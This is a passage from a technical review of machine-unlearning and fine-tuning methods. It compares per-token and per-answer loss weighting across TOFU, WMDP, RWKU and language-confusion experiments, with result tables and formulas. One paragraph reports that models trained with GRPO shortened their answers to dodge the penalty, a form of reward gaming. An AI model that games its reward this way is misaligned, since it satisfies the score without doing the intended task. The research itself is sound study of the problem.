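The compared methods differ in their training data as well as in the unit of text. TLPO trained on answers that the model wrote during training, so it could target the model's current faults. For DPO and ORPO, the original model wrote 16 answers to each prompt before training, and the researchers paired a clean answer with a faulty one. The ordinary loss used answers from a fixed dataset, which may explain why it lowered accuracy so much. These answers could also contain English, which the loss did not discourage, so its poor result in the strict setting is not surprising.

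Each DPO pair also consisted of two separate answers rather than light rewrites of each other, so much of the update probably had nothing to do with language. Choo and colleagues did not try two closer tests of granularity: replacing only the words in the wrong language in a faulty answer and training with DPO on the two versions, or applying DPO to single tokens at the confusion point.

The different source of the answers may also explain why ORPO did so much worse here than in Lee and colleagues' experiment. There, the ordinary loss trained weak models on new Korean answers, while here it mostly trained models on answers they could already write.

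Choo and colleagues also tried GRPO, with a reward of +1 for a clean answer and −1 for a faulty one. Like TLPO, GRPO trained on the model's own current answers, but it scored each answer as a whole. Three of the four models began to write shorter answers, two of them much shorter, probably because a short answer has fewer places for a wrong word. They therefore left GRPO out of the main comparison. Rewarding tokens at one position gives a model much less incentive to shorten the whole answer.

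TLPO depends on a detector that locates the fault precisely. People checked 10,937 detections in these languages and found 9 false alarms. A check based on writing systems could not tell French from Spanish, though, so such pairs would need another kind of detector. Choo and colleagues say the method suits faults with clear boundaries and would be hard to apply to general correctness or helpfulness, where the problem may not lie in any single token.

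### Spread to tokens outside the training set

Choo and colleagues tested whether penalizing some wrong-language tokens also makes others less likely. If it didn't, the penalty would have to cover every possible foreign word. They used 100 prompts where exactly three of the eight most likely tokens were in the wrong language. After training on those eight tokens, the three wrong ones became less likely, and so did seven wrong-language tokens outside the eight.

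Softmax alone could produce part of this result, because when the trained candidates gain probability overall, every other token must lose some, whatever its language. But in the fully trained models, the wrong-language tokens outside the top 16 became less likely as a group, and the other tokens outside the top 16 became more likely. Softmax alone would have scaled both groups by the same factor, so the difference must come from the parameters that the tokens share.

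Choo and colleagues conjecture that the model contains components specific to each language, and that suppressing some of a language's words weakens the component behind all of them. The geometry Razin and colleagues described offers a similar explanation. If tokens from one language have similar unembeddings, moving the hidden vector away from a few of them lowers the logits of the rest. The result for fully trained models is imperfect evidence of spread because a token outside the top 16 in one context may have been a candidate in another. This is less of a problem for the smaller test with 100 prompts.

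A penalty that spreads to similar tokens is useful when the whole group is unwanted, as foreign words are in this task. The tokens that compete with "Elara" are mostly other names, and the model should still be able to use some of them. FTPO's limit on untargeted logits discourages broad shifts, but it averages over Gemma's vocabulary of more than 250,000 tokens, so changing the logits of a few similar names adds almost nothing to the loss. The penalty on "Elara" could therefore spread to similar names, or one of them could become overused instead. Paech and colleagues did not measure the probabilities of unlisted names.

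## Memorised facts and the choice of one weight per answer or per token

A program can find a foreign word by its script, but it has no similar way to find the words that carry a memorised fact, so most unlearning methods penalise every token of an answer that states the fact. Researchers can then compare sequence-level and token-level training more closely than most other faults allow, because they can keep the text and the penalised positions the same and change only the weights, from one per answer to one per token.

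### Two hundred invented authors

Most of these experiments use TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, a benchmark released in 2024. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. These authors can't have appeared in the pretraining data, so a second model trained without the forgotten ones shows what perfect forgetting would look like.

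The benchmark has two main scores. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's outputs with the retrained model's. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed NPO, count a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, because the test then can't reliably distinguish the two models. Model utility combines results on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts.

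Gradient ascent does badly on both. When Zhang and colleagues used it to remove 1% of the authors from Llama-2-7B-chat, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then dropped sharply. On larger forget sets, forget quality never reached 0.05. One model answered even a question about the first president of the United States with "narr narr narr". Another, trained with an added loss on the retain set, correctly named George Washington but then produced "narrative narrator narrative narrator".

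Gradient ascent collapses because it keeps pushing at full strength after the model has stopped giving an answer. NPO pushes less and less once the model has stopped. Zhang and colleagues proved that NPO drifts far more slowly, and their experiments agreed. When the model had to forget 5% of the invented authors, only versions of NPO passed the 0.05 threshold. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss passed it while keeping most of the model's utility. One invented author's parents were an occupational therapist and a meteorologist, but the model now described them as a blacksmith and a midwife, which is roughly how a model that had never seen the answer would behave. Zhang and colleagues scored each method at its best epoch, which favours methods that soon collapse, so NPO's lead probably doesn't depend on when they stopped training.

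They also found, to their surprise, that the retain loss improved forgetting. Forget quality rose as they increased its weight from 0 to 2, but fell at 5. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts in it. Larger forget sets needed more weight on the retain loss. NPO could make the model forget 50% of the authors with a weight of 5, and 90% with a weight of 12.

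### NPO's formula applied to each token

Wang and colleagues, who proposed confidence-weighted ascent, wanted to know which training steps remove facts and which do damage. At each step they calculated

e = ∇R(D) · ∇L_u

L_u is the unlearning loss, R(D) is the ordinary loss on a dataset D, and the dot is the inner product of the two gradients. A small step of size η changes R(D) by about −ηe, so the step makes the model worse at predicting D when e is negative. The ideal step has a strongly negative e on the forget set and an e of zero or more on everything else.

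For gradient ascent on 5% of TOFU, e fell to about −350,000 on the forget set, mostly between steps 20 and 40, and fell at least as far on the other authors. Before step 20, the damage was greater on the forget set than on the rest, so stopping early would have avoided much of the harm. NPO's values were far smaller in magnitude. Its weights tended to be higher for answers that the model could lose with little damage elsewhere, but these answers often contributed little to removal, and some answers whose removal did harm elsewhere kept about half their weight.

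TNPO, which applies NPO's formula to each token, came closer to the ideal. With β at 4, a token whose probability has halved gets a weight of 0.12, regardless of how the rest of the answer has changed. e was strongly negative on the forget set and stayed near zero on the other authors.

The table shows extraction strength for Llama-2-7B. This measure depends on how much of the original answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest, and a score near 1 means a short opening is enough. "Kept" refers to 400 questions about other authors that were not used in unlearning. Every method also had a term that kept predictions on the retain set close to the reference model's.

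| Training | Forgotten, 5% task | Kept, 5% task | Forgotten, 10% task | Kept, 10% task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| TNPO | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Confidence-weighted ascent | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 |

NPO and TNPO differed in β as well as in the unit of weighting, because Wang and colleagues tuned each method separately and chose a β of 0.5 for NPO and 4 or 5 for TNPO. But a difference in overall strength can't easily explain the result, since a weaker penalty should remove less and preserve more, and NPO did worse at both.

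Training the model to give a replacement answer was the least effective method at removing memorised facts. On the 5% task, extraction strength on the authors the model was meant to forget was 0.84 after training, higher than before. This may be partly because the test supplies the opening of the original answer, skipping the point where the model would have begun its replacement.

Token-wise weighting can still unlearn too much. Like NPO, TNPO turns into gradient ascent as β approaches zero. With β at 0.1, damage to the model's knowledge of the other authors grew markedly in the last five or so of about 60 steps. Wang and colleagues reduced this damage by multiplying TNPO's weight by a power of the token's probability, as in confidence-weighted ascent, but this also weakened removal. Even near-zero values of e add up over a whole run, and no method in the table kept more than four fifths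 of the original score on other authors.

The weights also don't follow meaning very well. In an answer about an author who won "the illustrious Irwin Literary Prize" for "his contributions to literature", TNPO gave small weights to "Ir" and to the first part of "illustrious", and a fairly large one to "his".

### A better weight for the whole answer

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps one weight per answer but changes how it is calculated. Its first objection to NPO is that the weights started at 1 and mostly stayed near 1 through the first epoch, so NPO behaved much like gradient ascent and the model lost utility early.

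Their second objection is that NPO weights an answer only by how far its probability has fallen since training began. Two answers whose probabilities have fallen by the same factor get the same weight, even if one was much better memorised and is still far more likely. NPO also ignores length, although longer answers appear easier to forget. On the 5% task, its forget quality was 0.81 for the longer half of the answers and 0.58 for the shorter half.

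SimNPO, their remedy, drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token. With its optional margin set to zero, the weight on each token of an answer with n tokens is

w = (1/n) · 2q^β / (1 + q^β)

where q is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If two answers have the same q but one has 10 tokens and the other 50, each token of the shorter one gets five times the weight. On the 5% task, forget quality rose from 0.79 with NPO to 0.99, and utility from 0.57 to 0.58. Dividing by length helped even when β was zero, which removes the fading altogether.

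Fan and colleagues also tested the explanation on artificial data, where they could control sequence length. They trained a small GPT-2 model on sequences of numbered states, then made it forget one group of 20-state sequences and another of 5-state sequences. To match a retrained model's forgetting of the short sequences, NPO had to damage performance on the retained data more than SimNPO did. These results show that a single weight per answer can be improved considerably without switching to one weight per token.

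### Saturation and importance

*Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two reasons to give a token more weight. Weighting by saturation emphasises tokens the model still predicts confidently, because there is more left to unlearn. Weighting by importance emphasises tokens that carry the fact, such as the names of the universities an author attended.

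To test importance directly, Yang and colleagues labelled the key tokens in TOFU by hand. Four team members reviewed each answer, and at least two had to agree on a label. Key tokens got a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.3. To weight by saturation, they used p/(p+1), where p is the token's current probability. Both methods helped the model retain more than unweighted training did. They conclude that saturation is more effective overall, but their results are inconsistent. In their charts, saturation is better for retention and importance is better for removal, while their table of exact scores shows the reverse. Multiplying the two weights gave the best retention in that table.

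Key tokens usually had low probabilities, so the two aims conflict. A simple saturation weight is p^β, the same as in confidence-weighted ascent, and a simple importance weight is (1−p)^β. The final method, SatImp, multiplies p^5 by (1−p). This weight is largest when p is about 0.83 and falls towards zero both for tokens that the model predicts with near certainty and for tokens that it has already unlearned.

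The next table gives their results for Llama-2-7B on the 5% task. The last column is forget quality.

| Training | Weight set for each | Forgotten | Kept | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1 × 10^−14 |
| NPO | answer | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| SimNPO | answer | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.0001 |
| Confidence-weighted ascent | token | 0.0002 | 0.66 | 8 × 10^−8 |
| SatImp | token | 0.003 | 0.69 | 2 × 10^−17 |

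The token weights clearly do best on extraction strength but much worse than NPO on forget quality, where SatImp scores even lower than the model before unlearning. Wang and colleagues had found the same conflict on this task, where TNPO's forget quality was no better than before training. Confidence-weighted ascent beat NPO on both measures with Phi-1.5, a smaller model, so the two measures don't always conflict.

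A likely reason is that even after perfect forgetting, a model could still guess some of the old answers from the question. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, measured how likely the original answers were under a model retrained without the forgotten authors, and found a wide range. A penalty that drives every answer's probability towards zero leaves the model safe from extraction but easy to distinguish from one that never learned the facts. Whether one weight per answer or per token is better therefore depends partly on the goal. For a leaked phone number, making extraction difficult matters most, and the token weights did that better.

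### Finer weights or better-shaped weights

Yang and colleagues come closest to testing granularity alone. They used the same two formulas, p^β and (1−p)^β, to set one weight per token, per group of tokens, per answer or per batch of answers. With the saturation formula, finer weights generally gave a better balance between removal and retention, and coarse weights removed much less as β rose. With the importance formula, finer weights preserved more but removed less.

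Switching from one weight per token to one per answer may also change how the weight varies with probability. If 30 tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.04. A weight equal to the fifth power of the probability would be 0.59 for each token but about one ten-millionth for the answer. A formula that works for tokens can therefore almost stop training on a long answer, unless the answer's weight is based on an average over its tokens.

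Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, tried to separate the two causes. Their method also sets a weight for each token, but it has no fixed reference model and compares the token's probability p with 1−p. Apart from a division by the answer's length, the weight is

w = β p^β / (p^β + (1−p)^β)

With β at 2, this weight is 1.98 for a token with a probability of 0.9, exactly 1 at 0.5, and 0.02 at 0.1. Training therefore still has a substantial effect on tokens of middling probability, but very little on improbable ones.

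The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on 132 short questions and answers about Harry Potter, then measured how much it still knew about the books. The original model scored 40.0, and the full method reduced this to 0.7. The score was 21.2 when they put the fixed reference model back, and 35.0 when they used one weight per answer instead of one per token. Removing the reference model and using a weight for each token both helped, and the token weights apparently helped more.

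However, the two reduced versions also barely lowered MMLU, from 60.5 before training to 60.2 and 60.3, so they may just have needed a stronger setting. The answer-level version may also have lost the benefit of the new formula, because the probability of a whole answer is usually so small that one minus that probability is close to 1 and barely varies.

The same researchers provide the best evidence that a finer unit isn't enough. They used WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and trained without any retain data. The table shows accuracy on its biology questions, where lower is better, and on MMLU. Guessing would score about 25% on either.

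| Training | Weight set for each | Hazardous biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 63.7% | 58.1% |
| NPO | answer | 62.7% | 56.9% |
| SimNPO | answer | 27.1% | 47.4% |
| Confidence-weighted ascent | token | 24.6% | 23.3% |
| SatImp | token | 24.3% | 26.3% |
| CALIBURN | token | 28.4% | 51.4% |

Two of the three methods with token weights destroyed the model's general knowledge. SimNPO, which uses one weight per answer, preserved most of it and removed nearly as much of the targeted knowledge. CALIBURN preserved somewhat more general knowledge than SimNPO but removed slightly less of the targeted knowledge. The two methods that destroyed general knowledge here had done well on TOFU, where a retain loss preserved the model's other knowledge.

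Per-token weights thus explain a good part of the gains on TOFU, where TNPO beat NPO with the same formula, but they don't protect a model by themselves. Without retain data, the shape of the weight mattered more than whether it applied to the whole answer or to each token, and a good per-answer weight did far less harm than a poor per-token one.

### Rewards for blocks of text

All these methods penalise fixed answers from the dataset. Lu and colleagues' method, DareU, instead has the model write its own answers and trains it with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in the toxicity experiments. Before unlearning, they train a small classifier to recognise which contributor's data an answer draws on. The reward is higher when an answer no longer resembles the data that contributors want removed.

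The classifier's reward avoids a problem with penalties based on probability, which can favour nonsense. In one example, the original model gave the string "keen keen keen" a lower probability than a fluent wrong answer. The classifier scored the fluent answer 0.006 for resemblance to the forgotten data and the nonsense 0.28, so its reward favours fluent text.

DareU scores the unfinished answer after each block of tokens, gives every token in the block that score, and averages it with the scores of earlier blocks. Lu and colleagues compared this with a single reward for the whole answer and with a new score at every token. The table shows ROUGE-L against the original answers for Llama-2-7B after training to forget 10% of TOFU. For the forgotten authors, the best result is the one closest to the retrained model's.

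| Model | Forgotten authors | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Retrained without them | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| One reward per answer | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| One reward per block | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| One reward per token | 0.43 | 0.80 |

Blocks did much better than whole answers and about as well as single tokens, with fewer classifier calls. The comparison tests the unit fairly directly because the starting model, classifier and algorithm stayed the same, though the total strength of the reward may have differed. The answer-level model forgot least and kept slightly more about the other authors, as expected from weaker training.

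Wu and colleagues found something similar for toxicity, where a reward after each sentence worked better than one for the whole text. In both cases the reward depended on the text so far, so it could indicate roughly where the unwanted content appeared. TNPO's token weights don't contain this information, because they depend only on each token's probability under the trained model and the reference model. DareU is slower than NPO because it generates answers. Unlearning took 471 seconds with DareU and 137 with NPO, while retraining on the remaining data took 1,224.

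### Where negative training leads

A penalty doesn't specify what the model should write instead, even when each token has its own weight. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested whether training with penalties still moves a model steadily towards particular answers. They recorded the fully trained model's answers to held-out prompts. At each earlier checkpoint, they then computed the inner product of the gradient of the training loss and the gradient of the ordinary loss on those final answers. A positive value means that the next training step makes the final answers more likely.

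They tested NPO on the 5% TOFU task with Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, saving a checkpoint every 10 steps for 70 steps. The average value was positive throughout, so NPO kept pushing towards much the same replacements, although its training data contained only answers to avoid.

The downward push worked differently in DPO, which also trains on preferred answers. On prompts like those in training, most of the effect came from the preferred answers, and the downward push had no clear direction. On prompts from a different dataset, the downward push at first moved the model away from the final answers and later moved it towards them. The researchers used this pattern to design versions of these methods that change the relative strength of the upward and downward pushes during training. These versions beat the originals on preference, reasoning and tool-use tasks.

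We should expect NPO's values to be positive on balance, because the measure's target is whatever the model ended up writing, and only NPO's penalty moved the model there. The new finding is that the values stayed positive at every checkpoint. A positive value doesn't mean that the replacements are good, since a model on its way to answering everything with "narr narr narr" could also score positively.

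## Memorised facts and the choice of tokens to penalise

Weighting the penalty by a token's probability can stop training from lowering that probability too far, but it gives little indication of which words state the fact. One TOFU answer about the professions of Carmen Montenegro's parents repeats the question, adds that both parents "had respectable professions", and then gives the facts: "her mother worked as a Waiter/Waitress, while her father was an Optometrist." Only two of the answer's 19 words hold what the model should forget. Penalising every token also makes "her father was an" less likely, and the model needs those words to describe the parents of authors it should remember.

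### Labels, parsers and second models

The most direct way to find the words to penalise is to have people mark them, as Yang and colleagues did for TOFU. This is slow, and it requires someone to read any private documents in the forget set. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, automated the labelling in two ways. In one, ChatGPT separated the words with unwanted information in each answer from the general ones. In the other, a small model, DistilBERT, predicted each word from the question and the rest of the answer, and any word it got wrong counted as unwanted. This second method would probably mark "Optometrist" and not "worked", but it might also mark "respectable", which training should leave alone.

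ChatGPT's labels gave a better balance between forgetting and general ability, but ChatGPT couldn't label the Harry Potter books because each sample was about 175,000 words, which exceeded its length limit.

A method called FUNDIAL chooses which tokens to penalise by using a parser to pick out the nouns. In the example, the nouns include "Optometrist" but also "parents", "mother", "father" and the author's name. The name was already in the question, so making it less likely does not remove any fact.

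*Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) compares two extra models, one trained on all the data and the other only on the retain set. If their probabilities for a token differ by more than a threshold, the token probably depends on the forget set. This test should select "Optometrist" but not "was". To remove the whole phrase, training then penalises the five tokens centred on each selected one, so it also penalises some of the grammatical words around "Optometrist".

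The extra models can be language models or tables of how often short word sequences occur, which take up only about 20 megabytes. On a set of BBC news articles, gradient ascent with a retain loss lowered the model's score on the facts it should keep from 0.55 to 0.17. Using the tables to select which tokens to penalise raised that score only to 0.20, with forgetting still almost complete. On TOFU, selection raised the corresponding score for the remaining authors from 0.39 to 0.44, but scores on real authors and general facts fell slightly.

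### Entropy and attribution

Two methods from 2026 need no labels or extra models. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, weight each token by the entropy of the model's prediction at that position, which is high when many different words are plausible. After "her father was an", the model could continue with many professions, while after "Carmen" it can hardly write anything but "Montenegro". The weight on token i of an answer with n tokens is

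w_i = n · H_i / (H_1 + H_2 + … + H_n)

where H_i is the entropy at that position. The weights always add up to n, so the method moves the penalty between tokens without changing its total weight.

Entropy can distinguish between cases where the correct token has the same probability. Suppose that probability is 0.5. If one other token has the remaining 0.5, the entropy is 0.69, but if a hundred tokens share it equally, the entropy is about 3.0. In the example, the method gives high weights to "Wait" and "Opt", the first tokens of the two professions. The later tokens need little penalty because usually only one continuation is likely after a token like "Opt".

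Entropy is less obviously suited to memorised facts, because a model has little uncertainty about an answer it has memorised. Before unlearning, the smallest model that Koh and colleagues tested gave the key tokens an average probability of 0.957. The method relies on small differences in the remaining uncertainty, which a temperature setting can enlarge.

Entropy weights worked well on small models. On the 10% TOFU task, they achieved higher forget quality than NPO with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model (0.32 against 0.09) and a 3-billion-parameter one (0.47 against 0.08). NPO did better with Llama-2-7B (0.47 against 0.01), although it reduced that model's general ability more. Entropy weights also lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's average probability on the key tokens to 0.415, the same as in a model retrained without the forgotten authors, compared with 0.568 under NPO.

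Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, use attribution to measure how much each answer token depends on the question. They hide the nouns in the question and record how much each answer token's log-probability changes. If the question is about someone's parents, the change should be large for a token that depends on who that person is and small for "an". Each token's score is weighted 70% on this change and 30% on entropy, and they penalise only the top-scoring 20% of tokens in each answer.

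The example suggests a weakness, because the answer repeats the author's name before it gives the professions. The name is therefore still in the model's context when it reaches "Optometrist", even though the question no longer contains it. As a result, the largest shift may fall on the repeated name rather than on the fact.

Even so, the selection improved all four methods Wu and Zhou tried. The table shows extraction strength for Llama-2-7B on the 10% TOFU task. The model should score low on the forgotten authors and high on the others.

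| Method | Forgotten, all tokens | Forgotten, top 20% | Kept, all tokens | Kept, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Confidence-weighted ascent | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| RMU | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

RMU pushes the model's internal representations of the forget text towards random vectors. For RMU and the other three methods, the loss function stayed the same while the choice of tokens changed, so the results are fairly direct evidence that selecting tokens helps. Confidence-weighted ascent gained least from selection, perhaps because its weights already prevent much of the damage to the model. Penalising 60% of the tokens gave results close to those from penalising all of them.

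Wu and Zhou also prove that penalising only selected tokens makes the updates less noisy. They call a parameter change signal if it helps to remove the fact and noise otherwise. If the selection includes every token that carries the fact, the signal-to-noise ratio improves roughly in proportion to the answer's length divided by the number of those tokens. For two words out of 19, it improves by a factor of nine or ten, up to a constant. The proof assumes that, on average, penalising "Optometrist" only removes the fact and penalising "was" only does damage. The first half of that assumption is doubtful, because when Zhou and colleagues applied NPO only to the words ChatGPT had labelled as unwanted, the general words in the same answers also became less likely.

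### Tokens that conflict with the retain set

*Learning What to Forget* introduces Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning (ATWU), which builds the choice of tokens into the training objective. A penalty on "was" does harm because answers in the retain set use the word in the same way. A token is therefore worth penalising if the model can stop producing it and still do as well as possible on the retain set. The researchers define the conflict for a set A of tokens as

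κ(A) = min_θ [ R(θ) − R* + Σ_(i∈A) (ℓ_i(θ) − ℓ_min) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, R(θ) is the loss on the retain set, and R* is the lowest value that loss can take. The forget loss on token i is ℓ_i, and its lowest possible value is ℓ_min. The conflict is zero if some choice of parameters brings the retain loss to R* and the forget loss on every token in A to ℓ_min. Adding tokens to A cannot reduce the conflict.

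The theorem assumes that the forget set's tokens separate into those that carry the facts and those that are structural. Under this separation assumption, suppressing all the fact tokens together does at most a small amount of harm, ε, while suppressing even one structural token does more harm than ε by at least some fixed gap.

Suppose that training chooses the parameters and the tokens together, and that the number of tokens to select is fixed. If that number is no larger than the true number of fact tokens, every optimal solution selects only fact tokens. If the two numbers are equal, the solution selects all the fact tokens, and the model is the same as if it had been trained with correct labels.

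A selection of only fact tokens has an objective value of at most ε. A selection that includes a structural token has a value at least as high as that token's alone, which is more than ε, so it can't be the best.

The researchers acknowledge that the assumption of a clean division may hold only approximately for natural language. Large networks pose another problem, because the conflict depends on the best parameters that exist, not the ones training would find. A network with billions of parameters could in principle learn to avoid "was" in this one sentence about Carmen Montenegro and use it normally everywhere else. The conflict for "was" would then be close to zero, and the gap would disappear. In practice, the conflict appears because training tends to change predictions in similar contexts together, but the theorem does not cover that process.

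The theorem also requires the forget loss to have a lowest value, which rules out plain gradient ascent. ATWU uses the loss p^β · log p, where p is the token's probability. If p^β is differentiated along with log p, this loss is lowest when p is e^(−1/β). With the β of 7 used on TOFU, that is 0.87, which is too high to count as forgetting. The model forgot far more than this would predict, probably because training treats p^β as a fixed weight at each step, as in confidence-weighted ascent. That update has the same gradient as p^β/β, which is lowest at a probability of zero, so the theorem can still apply.

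### Training the scorer

Computing the conflict directly would require a full training run for every token. ATWU instead learns a scorer, which gives token i the weight

g_i = σ(w · h_i)

where h_i is the model's hidden vector at that token and w is a vector of learned numbers. The whole objective is

L = αR(θ) + γ Σ g_i · p_i^(βg_i) · log p_i + λ_H Σ H(g_i) + λ_ρ (ḡ − ρ)²

The first two terms are the retain loss and the weighted forget loss. The third is lowest when each weight is 0 or 1, and the fourth keeps the average weight ḡ near a chosen share ρ. The Greek letters in front of the terms set their relative strength.

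1. It starts with w at zero, so every token has a weight of one half.
2. It holds the scorer fixed and updates the model for several steps, five in the main setting.
3. It holds the model fixed and updates the scorer once.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the end of training.

While the model is fixed, the retain loss doesn't depend on the scorer, so the scorer learns to favour tokens whose forget loss is already low. These are broadly the tokens to which the model has started to assign lower probability. "Was" stays likely because training on the other authors keeps raising its probability, but nothing in the retain set does this for "Optometrist" after Carmen Montenegro's name.

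This also explains why a scorer trained only on the original model works badly. That model predicts nearly every word of a memorised answer with confidence, so the scorer has little to distinguish the tokens by. In tests with an earlier version of the code, which measured forgetting minus damage, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 26.1 with such a scorer and 66.6 with the usual method. With a scorer taken from a finished run and frozen, a new run scored 71.6. The scorer apparently has to be trained on a model that is partly through unlearning, but it doesn't have to keep changing with the model.

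The limit on the average weight mattered most among the extra terms. Versions with it scored at least 61.2, compared with at most 50.0 for versions without it. The trained scorer also gave high weights to the right words in new sentences about real people, such as "swimming" in one about Michael Phelps.

### Comparison on TOFU

The main comparison used Llama-3.1-8B on the 10% TOFU task. A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged answers to reworded questions. "Forgetting" is the percentage fall in the worst-case score on the forgotten authors, and "damage" is the percentage fall in the average score on the other authors. The final score is forgetting minus damage. The win rate compares the trained model's answers to ordinary instructions with the original model's, so 50% means equal quality.

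| Method | Token weights | Forgetting | Damage | Score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | none | 48.0 | 5.0 | 43.0 | 48.5% |
| DPO | none | 59.5 | 15.0 | 44.5 | 38.5% |
| Confidence-weighted ascent | probability | 66.8 | 4.8 | 62.1 | 60.0% |
| SimNPO | none | 69.3 | 6.5 | 62.8 | 50.5% |
| SatImp | probability | 78.6 | 3.0 | 75.6 | 53.5% |
| RMU | none | 87.2 | 1.3 | 85.9 | 50.5% |
| JensUn | none | 98.0 | 9.6 | 88.3 | 11.0% |
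| ATWU | learned | 95.2 | 3.5 | 91.7 | 58.0% |

JensUn, which replaces the usual losses with a bounded measure of the difference between distributions, made the model forget the most, but its answers became highly repetitive and won only 11% of comparisons.

In ATWU's comparison, RMU beat both methods that weight tokens by probability and did the least damage, although it selects no tokens. This result depends heavily on tuning. Wang and colleagues had found RMU worse than several preference-based methods. Wu and Zhou, who applied it in the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, found that it preserved the least knowledge of the four methods they compared. For ATWU's comparison, each method was tuned over many settings, and the layer chosen for RMU was much earlier. A token-weighted method that beats a poorly tuned RMU is therefore little evidence that selecting tokens helps.

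Two other methods also avoid selecting the tokens that state the fact. *TULIP* (2026) chooses a layer for each input and tries to stop the network from forming the unwanted token there. In *Distribution Preference Optimization*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2025) build two distributions over all possible next tokens: a preferred one that makes the model's most confident choices less likely, and a rejected one that makes them more likely. They report a forget quality of 0.86 on the 10% TOFU task, against 0.45 for the best competing method. However, one answer they count as successful forgetting still states the fact the model was meant to forget, that the author's earlier books were in English.

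ATWU's lead was smaller or absent in other settings. With the same 8-billion-parameter model on the 1% task, which covers only two authors, ATWU scored 50.0, probably because the scorer had too few examples to learn from, while DPO scored 70.6 but had a win rate of only 36%. On the 10% task with a 1-billion-parameter model, JensUn scored 82.8 and ATWU 78.1, though JensUn again damaged the model's writing.

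Each final result comes from a single run, so ATWU's 5.8-point lead over RMU could be partly chance. The judge agreed with human annotators on about 96% of a sample of 440 answers, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the largest gaps.

### Paragraphs about real people

RWKU, a benchmark for removing knowledge of public figures, is harder. The forget data are paragraphs about each person, but the test consists of questions. The researchers trained Phi-3-Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, to forget ten people at once. RWKU has no retain set, so they used text about ten other people as one.

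They also added learned token weights to other losses. The table shows each result without the weights, then with them. In the last row, the version with weights is ATWU.

| Loss | Forgetting | Damage | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12.3 → 19.6 | 17.0 → 13.2 | 0.0 → 6.4 | 6.4 |
| NPO | 47.6 → 53.8 | 39.1 → 34.9 | 8.5 → 18.9 | 10.4 |
| SimNPO | 51.8 → 61.5 | 29.7 → 23.8 | 22.1 → 37.8 | 15.7 |
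| Confidence-weighted ascent | 78.0 → 81.4 | 26.1 → 22.7 | 51.9 → 58.7 | 6.8 |

The weights increased forgetting and reduced damage in every row. Simply making the penalty stronger or weaker would be unlikely to do both. For DPO and NPO, the weights on an answer add up to its number of tokens, so they redistribute the penalty much as the entropy weights do. The score understates DPO's gain because it can't go below zero, and DPO's damage originally exceeded its forgetting by 4.7 points.

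The choice of loss still mattered more than the learned weights. NPO with learned weights scored far below confidence-weighted ascent without them. Even with ATWU, the model lost more than a fifth of its performance on the people it should remember, compared with 3.5% on the main TOFU task.

### Correct labels with the wrong loss

An ablation with the 1-billion-parameter model separates the effect of the choice of tokens from the effect of the shape of the loss. The researchers treated Zhou and colleagues' labels as correct and used them to penalise only the words that state the facts. The table shows scores on the 10% TOFU task. All the methods also trained on the retain set.

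| Token weights | Plain gradient ascent | Saturated loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 41.5 |
| Learned scorer | 27.2 | 58.5 |
| Correct labels | 39.5 | 86.2 |

Plain gradient ascent with correct labels did slightly worse than a saturated loss with no labels. Combining the labels with the saturated loss did far better than either of these. The labels added about 15 points under gradient ascent and 45 under the saturated loss. ATWU's full method, which also puts the learned weight into the exponent of the loss, reached 78.1.

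A likely reason is that the penalty in gradient ascent never fades, so the trainer has to keep it too weak to remove much of the fact in order to limit the damage. When the researchers tuned the methods without labels, they arrived at a weight of 0.12 for the gradient ascent term and 1.16 for confidence-weighted ascent. Huang and colleagues also had to keep gradient ascent weak on unfaithful summaries.

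NPO's fading penalty did not preserve the model's utility in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. On the 5% TOFU task, ordinary NPO reduced utility from 0.76 to 0.11. Limiting NPO to the labelled words helped, but utility still fell by 74%. They got better results with two changes. They added an ordinary loss on the general words in the forgotten answers, and they lowered the unwanted words' logits directly, because NPO can also make a word less likely by raising other logits. With both changes, the model kept more than 85% of its utility on the 5% task and 70% on the 10% task.

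Choosing tokens more accurately therefore doesn't guarantee better unlearning. The next table compares several methods on the same 1-billion-parameter model. "Agreement" is the percentage chance that a method gives a labelled word more weight than an unlabelled word from the same answer, so random weights would score 50.

| Basis for the weights | Agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Probability (confidence-weighted ascent) | 33 | 41.5 |
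| Difference between two language models | 54–63 | 27.2 |
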